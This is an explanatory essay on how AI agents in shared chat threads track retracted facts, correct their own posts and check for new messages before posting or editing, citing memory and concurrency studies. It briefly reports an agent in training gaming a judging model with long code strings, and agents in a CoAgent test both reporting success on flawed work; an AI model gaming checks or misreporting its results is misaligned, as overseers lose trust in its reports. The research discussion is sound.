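Doyle's system gets its reasons from the program that uses it, but people in a thread rarely write theirs down. Ana never said that she chose North Hall because it holds 200. The agent has to infer this, and *STALE* shows that models did badly at such inferences in May 2026.

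Chao and colleagues placed their 400 scenarios in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some scenarios, the earlier and later remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In others, a change in one fact affects another, as with the cyclist's broken leg. Chen's correction affects the booking in this indirect way.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses for the best model tested and for CUPMem, a prototype memory system built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

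| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact | CUPMem, same fact | CUPMem, related fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old belief still holds | 92 | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Assumes that it does | 30 | 14 | 78 | 75 |
| Requests help that depends on the new state | 71 | 55 | 32 | 43 |

Gemini averaged 55.2%, well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 15.7%. Most of the existing memory systems scored below 10%.

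Questions that assume the old state are hard partly because they look like ordinary requests. One is a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". Writing the plan seems helpful, but a correct response has to challenge the premise, which the user didn't ask about. The question also mentions the old fact and nothing from the new remark, which steers a search toward the old evidence. In the memory system LightMem, the old evidence ranked first for 84.5% of these questions and the new evidence for 7.5%. Even when LightMem retrieved the new evidence, it failed 99% of the time. Dana could cause the same problem by asking the agent to find a caterer "for the 150 people at North Hall".

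CUPMem handles conflicts when new information arrives rather than when someone asks a question. For each old memory that might be affected, it decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or record that the current value is unknown. It also checks memories about other subjects, so a message about an injury can trigger a review of a memory about commuting. When a question assumes something stale, CUPMem blocks the assumption. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%, although Gemini without CUPMem was better at acting on the new state.

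*STALE* tests systems on the history of a single user, who can normally be trusted about where they live or how they travel. It doesn't test whether a system can distinguish Ana's change of date, which she was entitled to make, from Dana's later mention of the old date.

### Following the consequences

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance directly to agent memory. Their system gives each memory one of four labels: active, needs verification, historical only or superseded. In their example, when an agent learns that a hotel is sold out, the system labels the old memory about the hotel superseded, a claim based on that memory needs verification, and a decision based on that claim historical only. A similar memory that doesn't depend on the old one stays active.

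The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six memories and one new piece of evidence. Each case had three questions. One asked about the present, one assumed the old state still held, and one asked about the past. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Present | Assumes the old state | Past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
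| Search that favours recent memories | 100 | 39 | 95 | 78 |
| A model rewrites old memories | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |
| Adapted from CUPMem | 97 | 43 | 100 | 80 |
| Linked notes, adapted from A-MEM | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

PACMI didn't wrongly discard a valid memory in any of the 100 cases, but the test gave it little opportunity to do so, because the researchers supplied the links between memories and every memory downstream of a change was affected by it.

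Following the chain also contributed less to the answers than the table might suggest. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors on the 300 questions instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six memories, so the model usually received both the new evidence and the affected memories and could often work out the consequences itself. Removing the separate check for outdated assumptions had a much larger effect, raising errors on questions that assumed the old state from 3 to 50 out of 100.

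Another study led by Yiqi Wang, PACMI's lead author, addresses both weaknesses of the test. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which infers the links from conversations. The study's 50 cases include 17 in which a belief should survive a change or needs only a limited revision.

For each possible link between two beliefs, StateGraph checks whether one would still hold if the other became invalid and everything else stayed the same. If it wouldn't, StateGraph discards the dependent belief when its premise later changes, but only after looking for other support. If the premise helped but wasn't essential, StateGraph marks the belief as uncertain. Its rate of wrongly discarding beliefs was 5.2%, which rose to 25.0% when the researchers made it discard every belief the links reached.

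These figures are early evidence. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and did not record how many times they ran each test. The same model also proposed the links, checked them and looked for other support, so it could repeat the same mistake at each step.

The agent can still use StateGraph's question in a thread by asking what would survive if the hall didn't hold 200. With 150 guests, Ana's choice would survive only if the true capacity is still large enough, but the guest count would survive regardless. *TRACE* (2026), which describes memory shared by several agents, adds that two statements on the same topic needn't affect each other. For example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. TRACE applies explicit withdrawals directly and checks inferred withdrawals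 against the original messages.

### Recording the reason at the time

An agent can avoid much of this inference by recording its reasons when it reaches a conclusion. The supporting facts are in its context then, but may not be when someone withdraws one of them weeks later. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another study led by Yiqi Wang, tested this with agents that publish software and other items. In one example, a software library passes a check that depends on a valid signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, there is a notice that the key has been revoked, with no mention of the library. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library.

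Agents whose memory stored separate facts published 62% of the items that had become invalid because of something they depended on. When the memory supplied nothing about the failed item and the agent made no new check, the agent published 645 of 657 items. Every record of a passed check had been true when the agent wrote it.

The Tether system stores the exact versions that each result depends on. If one of them fails, Tether shows the result as unsettled, and the agent checks again. This cut the rate from 62% to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Discarding all earlier results after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

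Tether works only if it has a record of the dependencies. The rate of wrong publications rose to 9.4% when users described a dependency in an earlier session than the check, and to 22.1% when they described it in a later one. Some weaker models also did not record dependencies or failures.

For North Hall, the agent should have added a line to its register on Monday: "Assumes 150 guests (message 2) fit in a hall for 200 (message 1)." When Chen withdrew message 1, ordinary code could have found the promise by searching the register for that message number. The agent should still recheck the hall's capacity before booking, because links between promises and messages can be missing from the register.

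*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping unresolved checks as well as the source, version and reason behind each claim. If Ana hasn't yet answered the question about a new hall, that question has to stay in the register, or a later update could make the plan look settled.

### Keeping old facts out of the way

The agent should keep a retracted claim in its history, but not among the facts it acts on. In PACMI's comparison, the method that rewrote old memories answered only 42% of questions about the past, because it had destroyed the earlier values. An agent that overwrote a retracted claim about a hall's capacity could not explain why it had told a caterer that the hall held 200.

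Old facts can also crowd search results. Poikarayil and colleagues used keyword search to give Qwen2.5-7B evidence from a list of 455 numbered facts, in which later facts replaced earlier ones. They varied how much evidence the search could return.

| Questions | Correct with up to 64 tokens of evidence | Correct with up to 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 45% | 32% |
| 74 with an older, conflicting fact | 25.7% | 12.2% |
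| 26 without one | 100% | 88.5% |

The evidence always included the current fact and, for the 74 questions with a conflict, the old fact too. Because both facts were present at every size, the longer results seem to have made the conflict harder to resolve. With a longer list of 2,310 facts, overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. In a separate test, the model answered 97 of 100 questions correctly when it received only the current fact. The researchers had used the correct answers to select those facts, so this result shows what the model could do with ideal evidence, not with the results of an actual search.

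They suggest retiring obsolete facts, ranking them lower or marking them inactive, while keeping a record of where they came from. The agent can do this by moving retracted rows from its state table to a separate history. It would search that history when someone asks about the past or when it has to correct something it did.

### Who withdrew the claim, and with what authority

In a group, someone other than the person who made a claim may say it is wrong. The evidence the agent needs depends on who wrote the message and what they are trying to change.

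| Situation | Example | Evidence to require | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author retracts | Chen withdraws the figure of 200 | A message from Chen's own account that clearly identifies the claim | Stops using the claim and rechecks what depends on it |
| Someone else corrects | Dana writes that the hall holds 120 | A reliable source, such as the venue, or Chen's agreement | Marks the capacity as disputed and holds the booking while it checks |
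| Two people disagree | Chen says 120, Ben says 180 | For a fact, a source that settles it; for a decision, an answer from the person entitled to decide | Keeps both positions with their authors |
| Someone forges a retraction | A pasted message appears to come from Chen | The sender's identity from the platform and confirmation from Chen | Pauses anything hard to undo and asks Chen |
| The author retracts by mistake | Chen was looking at the plan of South Hall | A further message from Chen or the venue's floor plan | Restores the old figure and records both changes |

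No study has tested these rules together. Chen can withdraw their own claim by saying so, but this removes only Chen's support for it. If Ben had independently confirmed the figure with the venue, Ben's claim would still stand and the capacity would be in dispute. Dana can't retract Chen's claim, but can give the agent a good reason to doubt it.

If the agent overwrote one person's view with another's, its record would keep whichever view came last. Anyone reading it later would think the capacity had been agreed, and new promises could depend on that figure. The PACMI paper mentions an approach that avoids this, Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance, which keeps several sets of assumptions side by side. The agent could record that 150 guests don't fit if Chen is right and do fit if Ben is right, so it would need to settle the matter before booking. If the two figures were 180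 and 220, the guests would fit either way, and the agent could book the hall without resolving the disagreement.

How much evidence an agent needs before acting on a doubtful retraction depends on what it plans to do. An unverified message from "Chen" is a good enough reason to delay a booking for an hour, which usually does little harm, but not to cancel one, since another group might take the hall before the real Chen replies. Someone could still stall the group with repeated false retractions, so the agent should say what it has paused and whose confirmation it needs, and resume if Chen denies having written the message.

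### How withdrawn information affects people and models

Information can keep affecting people's reasoning after they learn that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert examined it in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). In the North Hall thread, Ana could read Chen's correction and still plan for a roomy hall. The agent should ask which hall or guest number she now wants, because someone who has read a correction may not have revised their plans.

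Forgetting may be part of the reason. In his 1992 paper, Doyle summarises the objection that truth maintenance is a poor model of human thought because people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs. Someone who remembers that North Hall is suitable, but not why, has nothing to connect the new capacity to that belief.

Language models can make the opposite mistake. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score.

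All ten models almost always answered correctly before a reason was withdrawn. Afterwards, they were right 46.7% of the time when the answer should have stayed the same and 93.1% when it should have changed. They often seem to have rejected an answer because a reason for it was withdrawn. In some written explanations, a model excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the others.

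Letting the models reason briefly raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. The five models told to review the remaining evidence improved much less, by an average of 3.2 percentage points over four tasks. Training the same models on each task raised their accuracy by 32 to 53 points on answers that should not have changed, but most of the gain didn't carry over to other tasks.

On an event-tracking task, the models did somewhat worse when the answer should have changed (56.4%) than when it should have stayed the same (64.5%), so they didn't always change their answers too readily.

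Errors like these can resemble continued influence without having the same cause. The models had the original evidence in their context, so forgetting can't explain the errors in the way it might for people. Park and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the evidence or to the model's first answer, and found no consistent pattern across tasks.

A developer should therefore test whether the agent keeps a plan that the facts no longer support, and whether it drops one that they still support. For the second test, Chen could correct the capacity to 180 instead of 120. The agent should keep North Hall, because 150 guests still fit. Giving the model a table of current facts may work better than asking it to reconsider, since it wouldn't have to ignore withdrawn claims, but Park and colleagues didn't test this.

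### Correcting the agent's own posts

Suppose the agent had added "North Hall holds 200, so 150 guests will fit" to its Monday promise and had emailed the same figure to a caterer. Chen's correction would then show that two of the agent's own messages were wrong.

The agent's model may not notice unprompted that one of its earlier posts relied on a retracted claim. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that whether a model takes back an answer depends on whether it internally believes the answer is true. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped writing immediately after its answer 74% of the time, which left it no chance to correct itself. Altering its internal state to strengthen its belief in the answer raised that rate to 99%, and weakening the belief lowered it to 0.2%. It is safer for the runtime to keep a list of the agent's posts and the claims behind them, and to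 prompt a correction when someone withdraws one of those claims.

The agent should tell everyone who received the wrong claim and might act on it. A new message in the thread reaches the whole group, including people who read but don't post. The message should name Ana and Ben, whose next steps depend on the figure. The caterer isn't in the thread, so the agent should email them separately. If the agent copied the figure into a planning document, it has to correct that too.

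The correction should be a new message, because people who have already read the old one may not look at it again. The agent should also mark the old post as corrected and link it to the new one, for anyone who later finds it through a search. It shouldn't delete the post, because the group would lose the explanation for Ana's choice, and another agent might not learn of the deletion, as with deleted replies in Claude Tag.

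The wording should begin with what is true now:

> North Hall holds 120 people, so it is too small for our 150 guests. On Monday I wrote that it holds 200, but Chen has since withdrawn that figure. I have not booked the hall. The guest count is unchanged. Ana, would you like a larger hall or a shorter guest list? Ben, I'll send you the new cost before booking anything.

A correction should mention the old figure once, labelled as outdated in the same sentence, so that readers can tell which statement was wrong. Later messages and summaries should give only the current figure and a link to the correction, because even a labelled mention of the old one can mislead a small model.

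The line about the guest count tells people what they don't need to reconsider. The agent also takes responsibility for repeating the figure, without presenting it as its own discovery or blaming Chen. If the agent had misread a correct message from Chen, it should say that instead.

The agent should record in its history the original wording, the correction, the reason for it and the people it told. The caterer may already have planned tables for a larger room, so the agent should ask for a reply and keep the correction open until one arrives. If the caterer doesn't answer, the agent can ask Ana to call.

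## Checking for changes before posting or editing

Steering gives the model new messages between tool calls, but someone may still post while the agent is writing its correction to the group. The agent therefore needs to check for changes once more, at the moment it posts a message, sends an email or saves an edit.

### Optimistic concurrency control

Databases have the same problem when several programs read and change the same records. Most designers in 1981 relied on locks, which keep other programs away from a record until the program using it has finished. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, showed how to do without locks. They expected conflicts to be rare in a large database, so letting every program go ahead and redoing the few that conflicted would take less work than locking. Their method has three steps.

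1. **Read.** The program reads whatever it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
2. **Validate.** The database checks whether another program has meanwhile changed anything that this one read.
3. **Write.** If nothing has changed, the private copies replace the shared records. Otherwise the program starts again.

Let $R$ be the set of records the program read, and let $W_k$ be the set of records changed by the $k$-th program to finish in the meantime. Validation succeeds if

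$$W_k \cap R = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } k.$$

In the simplest version, the database validates and writes in one uninterrupted step, so no other change can happen between the two. A program could still fail validation repeatedly, so Kung and Robinson propose letting such a program run once while no other program can write.

An agent's draft corresponds to the private copy, and posting corresponds to the write. Kung and Robinson also validate programs that only return an answer, and agents likewise need to check for changes before posting an answer, even if they edit nothing. If Dana asks when the launch is and Ana changes the date while the agent is drafting, the agent's answer will be wrong.

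### A sequence check for threads

AgentChatBus' *Sync Protocol Guide* applies this idea to messaging software for agents and people. Each message in a thread has a number, and an agent that wants to post has to give the number of the last message it saw. By default, the server rejects the post if even one message has arrived since. Suppose the agent has read the North Hall thread up to message 7, Ben's approval, and Ana posts message 8 while the agent is drafting a reply. The agent submits its reply with the number 7, and the server rejects it because the thread is now at 8.

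When a reply is rejected, the agent receives the messages it missed and an instruction to write a new reply instead of resending the old one. Before it can post, the agent has to fetch the messages again, which also gives it a new reply token. Each token works only once, so an agent that repeats a request by mistake can't post the same reply twice.

An agent could still fetch Ana's message and resubmit its old draft with the number 8, and the server would accept it. The number also goes up only when someone posts, so the agent can't use it to detect that Chen has edited an earlier message. AgentChatBus also lets people post messages that only humans can read. These count as new messages, so they can cause the server to reject an agent's post, but the agent receives a placeholder instead of the text.

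### What a strict check costs

A check that rejects a draft after any new message works in a quiet thread but not in a busy one. Suppose messages arrive at random at an average rate $r$, and the agent needs time $t$ to write a draft. The chance that at least one message arrives during drafting is

$$P(\text{new message}) = 1 - e^{-rt}.$$

Each attempt succeeds with probability $e^{-rt}$. If the agent starts again after every rejection, the average number of attempts is the inverse of that probability:

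$$E(\text{attempts}) = e^{rt}.$$

| Messages in the thread | Time to draft | Chance of a new message | Average attempts | Average time until the reply appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every three hours | 5 minutes | 3% | 1.03 | 5 minutes |
| Six an hour | 5 minutes | 39% | 1.6 | 8 minutes |
| One a minute | 1 minute | 63% | 2.7 | 3 minutes |
| One a minute | 5 minutes | 99% | 148 | 12 hours |

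Messages tend to come in bursts, and an agent usually starts drafting just after someone has written, when others are likely to be writing too. So the chance of a rejection is probably higher than the thread's average message rate suggests.

In most checks, the agent must therefore decide whether a new message matters to the draft. If only a share $p$ of messages matters, the average number of attempts falls to $e^{prt}$. With one message a minute, a five-minute draft and one relevant message in ten, that is 1.6 attempts instead of 148. Revising the draft instead of starting again also helps. At one message a minute, a 30-second revision has a 61% chance of being finished before the next message arrives.

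AgentChatBus lets an administrator set how many unseen messages an agent can have and still post, but this limit is a poor substitute for judging relevance. If the limit were one, the agent could post "See you on the 14th" whether the unseen message was "Thanks!" or Ana changing the date.

### Rejecting edits to shared files

Researchers have tested several ways of handling such conflicts with agents that work on the same files. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, the closest of these to the database method. STORM gives every file a version number, records which versions an agent has read, and accepts the agent's edit only if none of those files has changed since the agent read them.

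When STORM rejects an edit, it returns the current text of the file, what has changed since the agent read it, and a list of other files that are out of date. The agent can then revise its work without rereading everything. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that agent so two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

The researchers tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries with the working code removed. The agents had to rewrite the code to pass the libraries' tests. The table shows the percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In every row but the first, up to four agents wrote code.

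| Method | Average pass rate per library | Share of all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 66.4 | 20.7 |
| Agents told to keep to their own files | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| Agents with separate copies, merged afterwards | 63.8 | 24.6 |
| STORM | 82.5 | 46.2 |

STORM also beat separate copies with the two other models tested, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With both, though, a single agent had a slightly higher average per library than STORM. On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce research papers, STORM scored highest with all three models, but with Sonnet its lead over separate copies was only 1.4 points.

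### Letting the agent judge and repair

STORM rejects an edit whenever a file the agent has read changes, even if the change is irrelevant. Agents often read far more than they use, so many of these rejections can be unnecessary. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead sends the agent a notice with the new value when something it has read changes. The model decides whether its plan depends on that value and, if so, repairs only the affected steps.

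In one test of CoAgent, agent A repairs services that run a faulty version of some software, while agent B sets up a trial copy of one of those services. B looks up the version before A repairs it, so the trial copy gets the faulty one. A doesn't repair the copy because it listed the services before the copy existed. Both agents report success. With CoAgent, B received a notice when A made the repair, then changed only the version in its copy. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds when B had to start over.

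If agents only notify each other of changes, two of them could keep revising their choices forever. For example, if one agent chooses a hall to suit the caterer while another chooses a caterer to suit the hall, each change could prompt another. CoAgent prevents this by putting the agents in a fixed order at the start. Each agent adapts only to changes by agents earlier in the order. If two changes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them, using an undo step that each tool prepares in advance, and reapplies them in the right order.

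Lyu and colleagues designed ten pairs of conflicting office and server tasks to compare five methods. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Method | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1× | Standard for the other methods |
| Both at once, without coordination | About 1.5× | Correct in 13% of runs |
| Locks | 1.04× | The agents blocked each other 0.81 times per run |
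| Full restart after a conflict | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run, with 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | Within 5% of the standard, with 1.15 times the tokens |

In 5 of CoAgent's 100 runs, the model received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Restarts would look better in ordinary work, where conflicts are less common than in these tests.

CoAgent's approach suits a thread, where most new messages don't affect a given draft. But a runtime can't put Ana in a queue or undo her message. It can instead always put people before the agent and have the agent adapt to what they write.

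### Merging edits automatically

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lets agents edit the same file at once. It stores the text in a conflict-free replicated data type, a structure whose copies become identical once they have received the same edits, in any order. Agents also have tools for claiming a file, announcing what they are doing and seeing what others have claimed. An agent can't claim a file that another agent holds, but agents can edit a file without claiming it.

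Cho and Lee compared six ways of organising work on one large task, writing an accounting program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the code and scored it from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, design and coding in sequence | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents with separate copies, combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| A single agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents with automatic merging only | 0.575 | 11 |
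| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
| AgentRoom, with the coordination tools as well | 0.669 | 14 |

Across four tasks and three models, single agents gave up early in 31% of runs, often leaving one unfinished file, compared with 5% for pairs in AgentRoom. But a pair uses about twice as much computing as a single agent in the same time, which may account for some of the difference. The average score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

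Cho and Lee conclude that coordination matters more than merging. Merging alone scored little better than a single agent, which fits that conclusion. But the gain from adding the coordination tools, from 0.588 to 0.669, is small enough to be due to chance.

### Edits that merge cleanly but contradict each other

Automatic merging keeps every character that people and agents type, but it doesn't check whether the result makes sense. Suppose Ana changes the date in the first paragraph of the invitation to 21 May while the agent adds "Parking is free on 14 May" at the end. The edits are in different places, so the software merges them without a warning, and the guests get an invitation with two dates.

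Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, tested agents that all wrote to one shared document. S-Bus rejects a write if anything the agent fetched has since changed, and the agent then rereads and tries again. This preserved every agent's contribution, but a model that judged the results found contradictions in 100% of them. Without S-Bus, the figure was 85.6%, because later writes replaced earlier ones and so removed some contradictions along with the agents' work. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus for agents that each write their own document and only read the shared ones.

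A server also can't easily tell what a draft depends on. In Khan's main test, the server saw requests in the same step for only 26% of the material agents referred to, because agents also use what they read earlier and still have in their context. A record of the whole session covered 99.8% of the material agents said they had used, though they often named things they hadn't used. For a thread, the runtime should likewise record everything it has put in the model's context since the work began.

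STORM acknowledges that version numbers can't catch conflicts of meaning. It asks each agent to put a one-line comment above its code saying who wrote it and what it is for. In the invitation, the agent could attach a comment to the date, naming Ana's message as the source. After any merge, it should reread the whole invitation and compare the dates, places and numbers with its state table.

### What people notice in a shared editor

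Automatic merging dates back to text editors built for people. In *Concurrency Control in Groupware Systems* (1989), Ellis and Gibbs describe GROVE, an editor in which several people could work on an outline at once and see each other's changes almost immediately. They found locks a poor fit because a person might have to wait for one, and it was unclear whether typing a letter should lock the word, the sentence or the paragraph, or when the lock should be released. If moving the cursor released it, someone who left a paragraph to copy a phrase from elsewhere might return to find that someone else had locked it.

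Their solution, operational transformation, applies each edit immediately on the author's screen and adjusts it before applying it on the others. Suppose two people have the text "abcd". One deletes the second character while the other deletes the third. If each computer applies the other's command unchanged, one screen shows "ad" and the other "ac". The software therefore changes "delete the third character" to "delete the second" on the screen where "b" is already gone, and both show "ad". If both people delete the same character, the software ignores the second command.

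Researchers later found cases in which this algorithm left the copies different, and developed several corrections. Google Docs adopted the general technique, which makes the copies identical but, like AgentRoom's merging, doesn't make the text in each copy consistent in meaning.

Greenberg and Marwood (1994), in *Real Time Groupware as a Distributed System*, examined how such methods affect users. A strict lock makes people wait before they can act. An optimistic method shows their action at once but may have to undo it, so text may appear and then vanish. They also point out that people often resolve conflicts themselves, so some systems need little technical control.

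When an agent's edit conflicts with a person's, the agent should hold its edit, because redoing a rejected draft takes some computing but doesn't frustrate the agent as it would a person. The software should never discard a paragraph Ana has just typed because the agent saved first.

### Two agents answering the same email

Without coordination, agents can also send two replies to one message. *Prevent duplicate and conflicting agent replies*, a guide from Nylas, whose software connects agents to email, gives three causes. The email service may deliver the same notification twice, two copies of the agent may pick up a message at once, or two different agents may watch the same inbox.

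The agent can ignore repeated notifications by keeping the identifiers of messages it has handled, as it does after a pause. If two copies of the agent are running, the runtime locks the thread so that only one can work on a reply at a time. The copy that gets the lock then checks again whether the agent has already answered, because another copy may have finished and released the lock moments earlier.

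Nylas' sample code would need some changes for a slow agent in a busy thread. Its lock expires after 30 seconds, in case the program crashes. If the model takes two minutes to write, a second copy of the agent can get the lock and start its own reply. The runtime should renew the lock while the model works, or take it only for the final check and sending. The second check looks only at the latest message, so if Ana writes after the agent has answered Ben, the code could answer Ben again. A list of the messages the agent has answered would prevent this.

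The sample code can also lose a message. It marks a message as handled before trying to get the lock, then stops if another copy of the agent holds the lock. This is correct for a duplicate of Ben's email, but if Ana's new date arrives while the agent is answering Ben, no copy will handle her message. The runtime should put it in a queue instead.

Locks don't determine which of two different agents should answer. Nylas recommends giving each agent its own inbox. In a group thread, the equivalent is to make one agent responsible for the thread and record its name where the other agents can read it. Announcing this in the chat is less reliable. In a small test by Cho and Lee, two agents announced at the same moment which files they would take, neither noticed the clash, and the run failed. All seven runs with a claiming tool succeeded.

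A sequence check gives some protection against duplicate answers even without an assigned agent. If two agents draft answers to Ben, the first one posted changes the thread, so the server rejects the second and shows its agent the posted answer. The server also rejects an agent's draft if Ana answers Ben first.

As a last defence, Nylas suggests that an agent stop and pass the matter to a person if it has already sent three messages in a thread within five minutes. This prevents the agent from endlessly answering its own messages or those of another agent.

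### Deciding whether to post at all

After a rejection, the agent may do best not to reply, because Ana may have already answered the question or the group may have moved on. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built an agent that makes a separate decision about when to speak. They tested it in Mafia, a game in which players discuss who among them secretly belongs to the mafia and vote to remove suspects. Players who talk too much or too little can look suspicious.

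The agent uses the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two roles. A scheduler repeatedly reads the chat and decides whether to send something or wait. If it decides to send, a generator writes the message, and the agent waits one second per word to imitate typing. With $n$ active players, the scheduler's instructions encourage it to speak when the agent has written less than $1/n$ of the messages and to listen when the agent has written more.

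In 21 games with 64 people in total, the agent's timing was close to that of the human players. It sent an average of 4.3 messages per discussion round, compared with 4.5 for a person, and won about as often. After each game, people guessed which player was the agent, and 59.6% of their guesses were right. Random guessing would have been right only about one time in seven, though Eckhaus and colleagues take the result as a sign that people struggled to detect the agent. The agent's messages were more than twice as long as people's, which may have given it away.

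The agent doesn't check for new messages before it posts, so anything that arrives while it decides, writes or waits has no effect on its message. Messages averaged about 11 words, so simulated typing alone added about 11 seconds in which the discussion could change. Eckhaus and colleagues note that people also start replies that cross with someone else's. That does little harm in a game, but an agent that confirms a booking should check for new messages first.

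Aiming for an equal share of messages doesn't suit work either. In a thread with Ana, Ben, Chen, Dana and one agent, the agent would try to write a fifth of the messages even if it had nothing useful to add. It should post when someone has asked it something, when it has to report on a promise, or when it has found a problem that nobody has mentioned. Separating the roles is still useful. The runtime can determine whether a reply is needed before the model drafts one, and again after the final check.

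### Between the check and delivery

A new message can still arrive between the check and the post. A chat service can prevent this by checking and posting in a single step, as Kung and Robinson's database does. Otherwise the agent has to fetch the thread and then post in a separate request. If one second passes between the two requests, the chance of a new message is about 1.7% at one message a minute and 0.2% at six an hour. A lock doesn't prevent this, because it stops other agents from posting but not people.

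A short gap between checking the thread and posting is usually acceptable if the post can be edited. The agent can reread the thread straight after posting and correct itself if someone else's message arrived in between.

Email needs a stricter check before sending because the agent can't change it afterward. Recipients may forward it or act on it before a correction arrives, and some may not be on the thread where the correction appears. An email chain also has no shared list of messages for the agent to check. If Ana has sent a new date that hasn't reached the agent's inbox, even a check just before sending will miss it.

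CoAgent treats sending email and making payments as actions it can't undo, so it doesn't carry them out until every agent earlier in the order has finished. People in a thread have no such finishing point, because Ana could change the date again at any time. The agent can instead ask the person who set the details to confirm them. For example, it can ask Ana to confirm the date and hall before it sends 150 invitations. It can also hold the finished email for a few minutes and check the thread once more before sending it. Someone could still change the details after that last check, but the hold lets the agent catch changes made within those few minutes.

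The harm from misjudging a message's relevance differs in the same way. A 5% error rate, as in CoAgent's tests, may be tolerable for chat replies that the agent can correct. Before emailing 150 guests, however, the agent should resolve any new message about the date, place or guest list, even if the model classifies it as harmless.

### A checklist before sending

The following list puts these methods in order for a single reply.

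1. Fetch every message that has arrived since the agent last read the thread. Fetch again the older messages that the draft relies on.
2. Compare the new messages with each date, number, name and promise in the draft. If one of them has changed, revise the draft.
3. Check whether anyone still needs the reply. If someone else has answered, drop it or post only what is missing.
4. Check that this agent is responsible for the thread and hasn't already answered the message.
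5. Check who will receive the reply, since people may have joined or left.
6. If the agent can't take the action back, get the details confirmed, hold the message briefly and repeat the first two steps.
7. Send it, using the chat service's own sequence check if there is one.
8. Read the thread again and correct the reply if another message crossed with it.

In a busy thread, the agent could keep revising without ever posting. A database can lock everyone else out for a moment, and STORM can reserve a file, but an agent shouldn't stop people from writing. After two revisions, it can instead post a short reply that says how far it has read. Suppose Ana has asked about River Hall as a replacement, and the discussion has continued while the agent was getting a price:

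> Ana, this answers your question from 10:15. I've read the thread up to Dana's message at 10:40. River Hall holds 180 people and costs €2,400 on 21 May. I haven't booked it. If the date or guest count has changed since 10:40, I'll need to get a new price.

Someone who changed the guest count at 10:42 can immediately see that the price doesn't account for the change. The agent should still read the later messages right after posting, so that nobody has to point out what it missed.

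## Testing an agent before it joins a thread

A developer can replay a thread like North Hall in a simulation to find many of these failures before anyone relies on the agent. A single pass or fail result gives the developer little information, though. If the agent books the wrong hall, the test also has to show whether the runtime failed to deliver Chen's correction, the model ignored it, or the agent can't book halls at all.

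### A simulation with a running clock

*ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) describes Agents Research Environments, the Meta platform on which Gaia2 runs. A test, called a scenario, contains apps such as email, chat and a calendar, each with its own data and tools. It also contains events, such as a friend's message, that occur either at a set time or at a set interval after another event. The clock runs while the agent works but jumps to the next event when the agent waits, so a scenario lasting hours can finish in minutes.

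A notification setting determines which events the agent is told about. At the low setting, it is notified only of messages from its user. The medium setting adds emails, chat messages, calendar changes and updates to orders and rides. The high setting adds everything else, such as new products in a shop. At any setting, the agent can still open the chat and check for messages.

A checker compares the agent's state-changing actions with a reference solution written by a person. It ignores actions that only read information, because there are many good ways to look something up. It first checks that the agent used each state-changing tool as many times as the reference does, then tries to match each reference action with one of the agent's. Values such as an email's identifier must be identical, while a language model judges whether two message texts are equivalent. The agent must also act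 in the required order and within any time limits.

The checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. A language model that judged whole runs against the same criteria agreed on only 72%, mostly because it passed too many. But during training, an agent learned to fill its answers with long strings of code that the checker's judging model wrongly accepted, until the researchers added a check on message style. Developers should therefore read some of the runs that pass.

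### North Hall as a scenario

The platform is designed for one user, but the North Hall thread has four people. One solution is to send messages meant for the agent through the user's channel, each labeled with its writer's name, and put everything else in a group chat. The scenario below continues past Wednesday morning to test whether the agent can finish the job.

| Time | Event | How to write it |
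|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Chen gives the capacity as 200 | Existing chat message |
| Monday 9:05 | Ana asks for North Hall on 14 May | Message to the agent |
| Monday 9:10 | The agent promises to book it and send invitations | Reference action |
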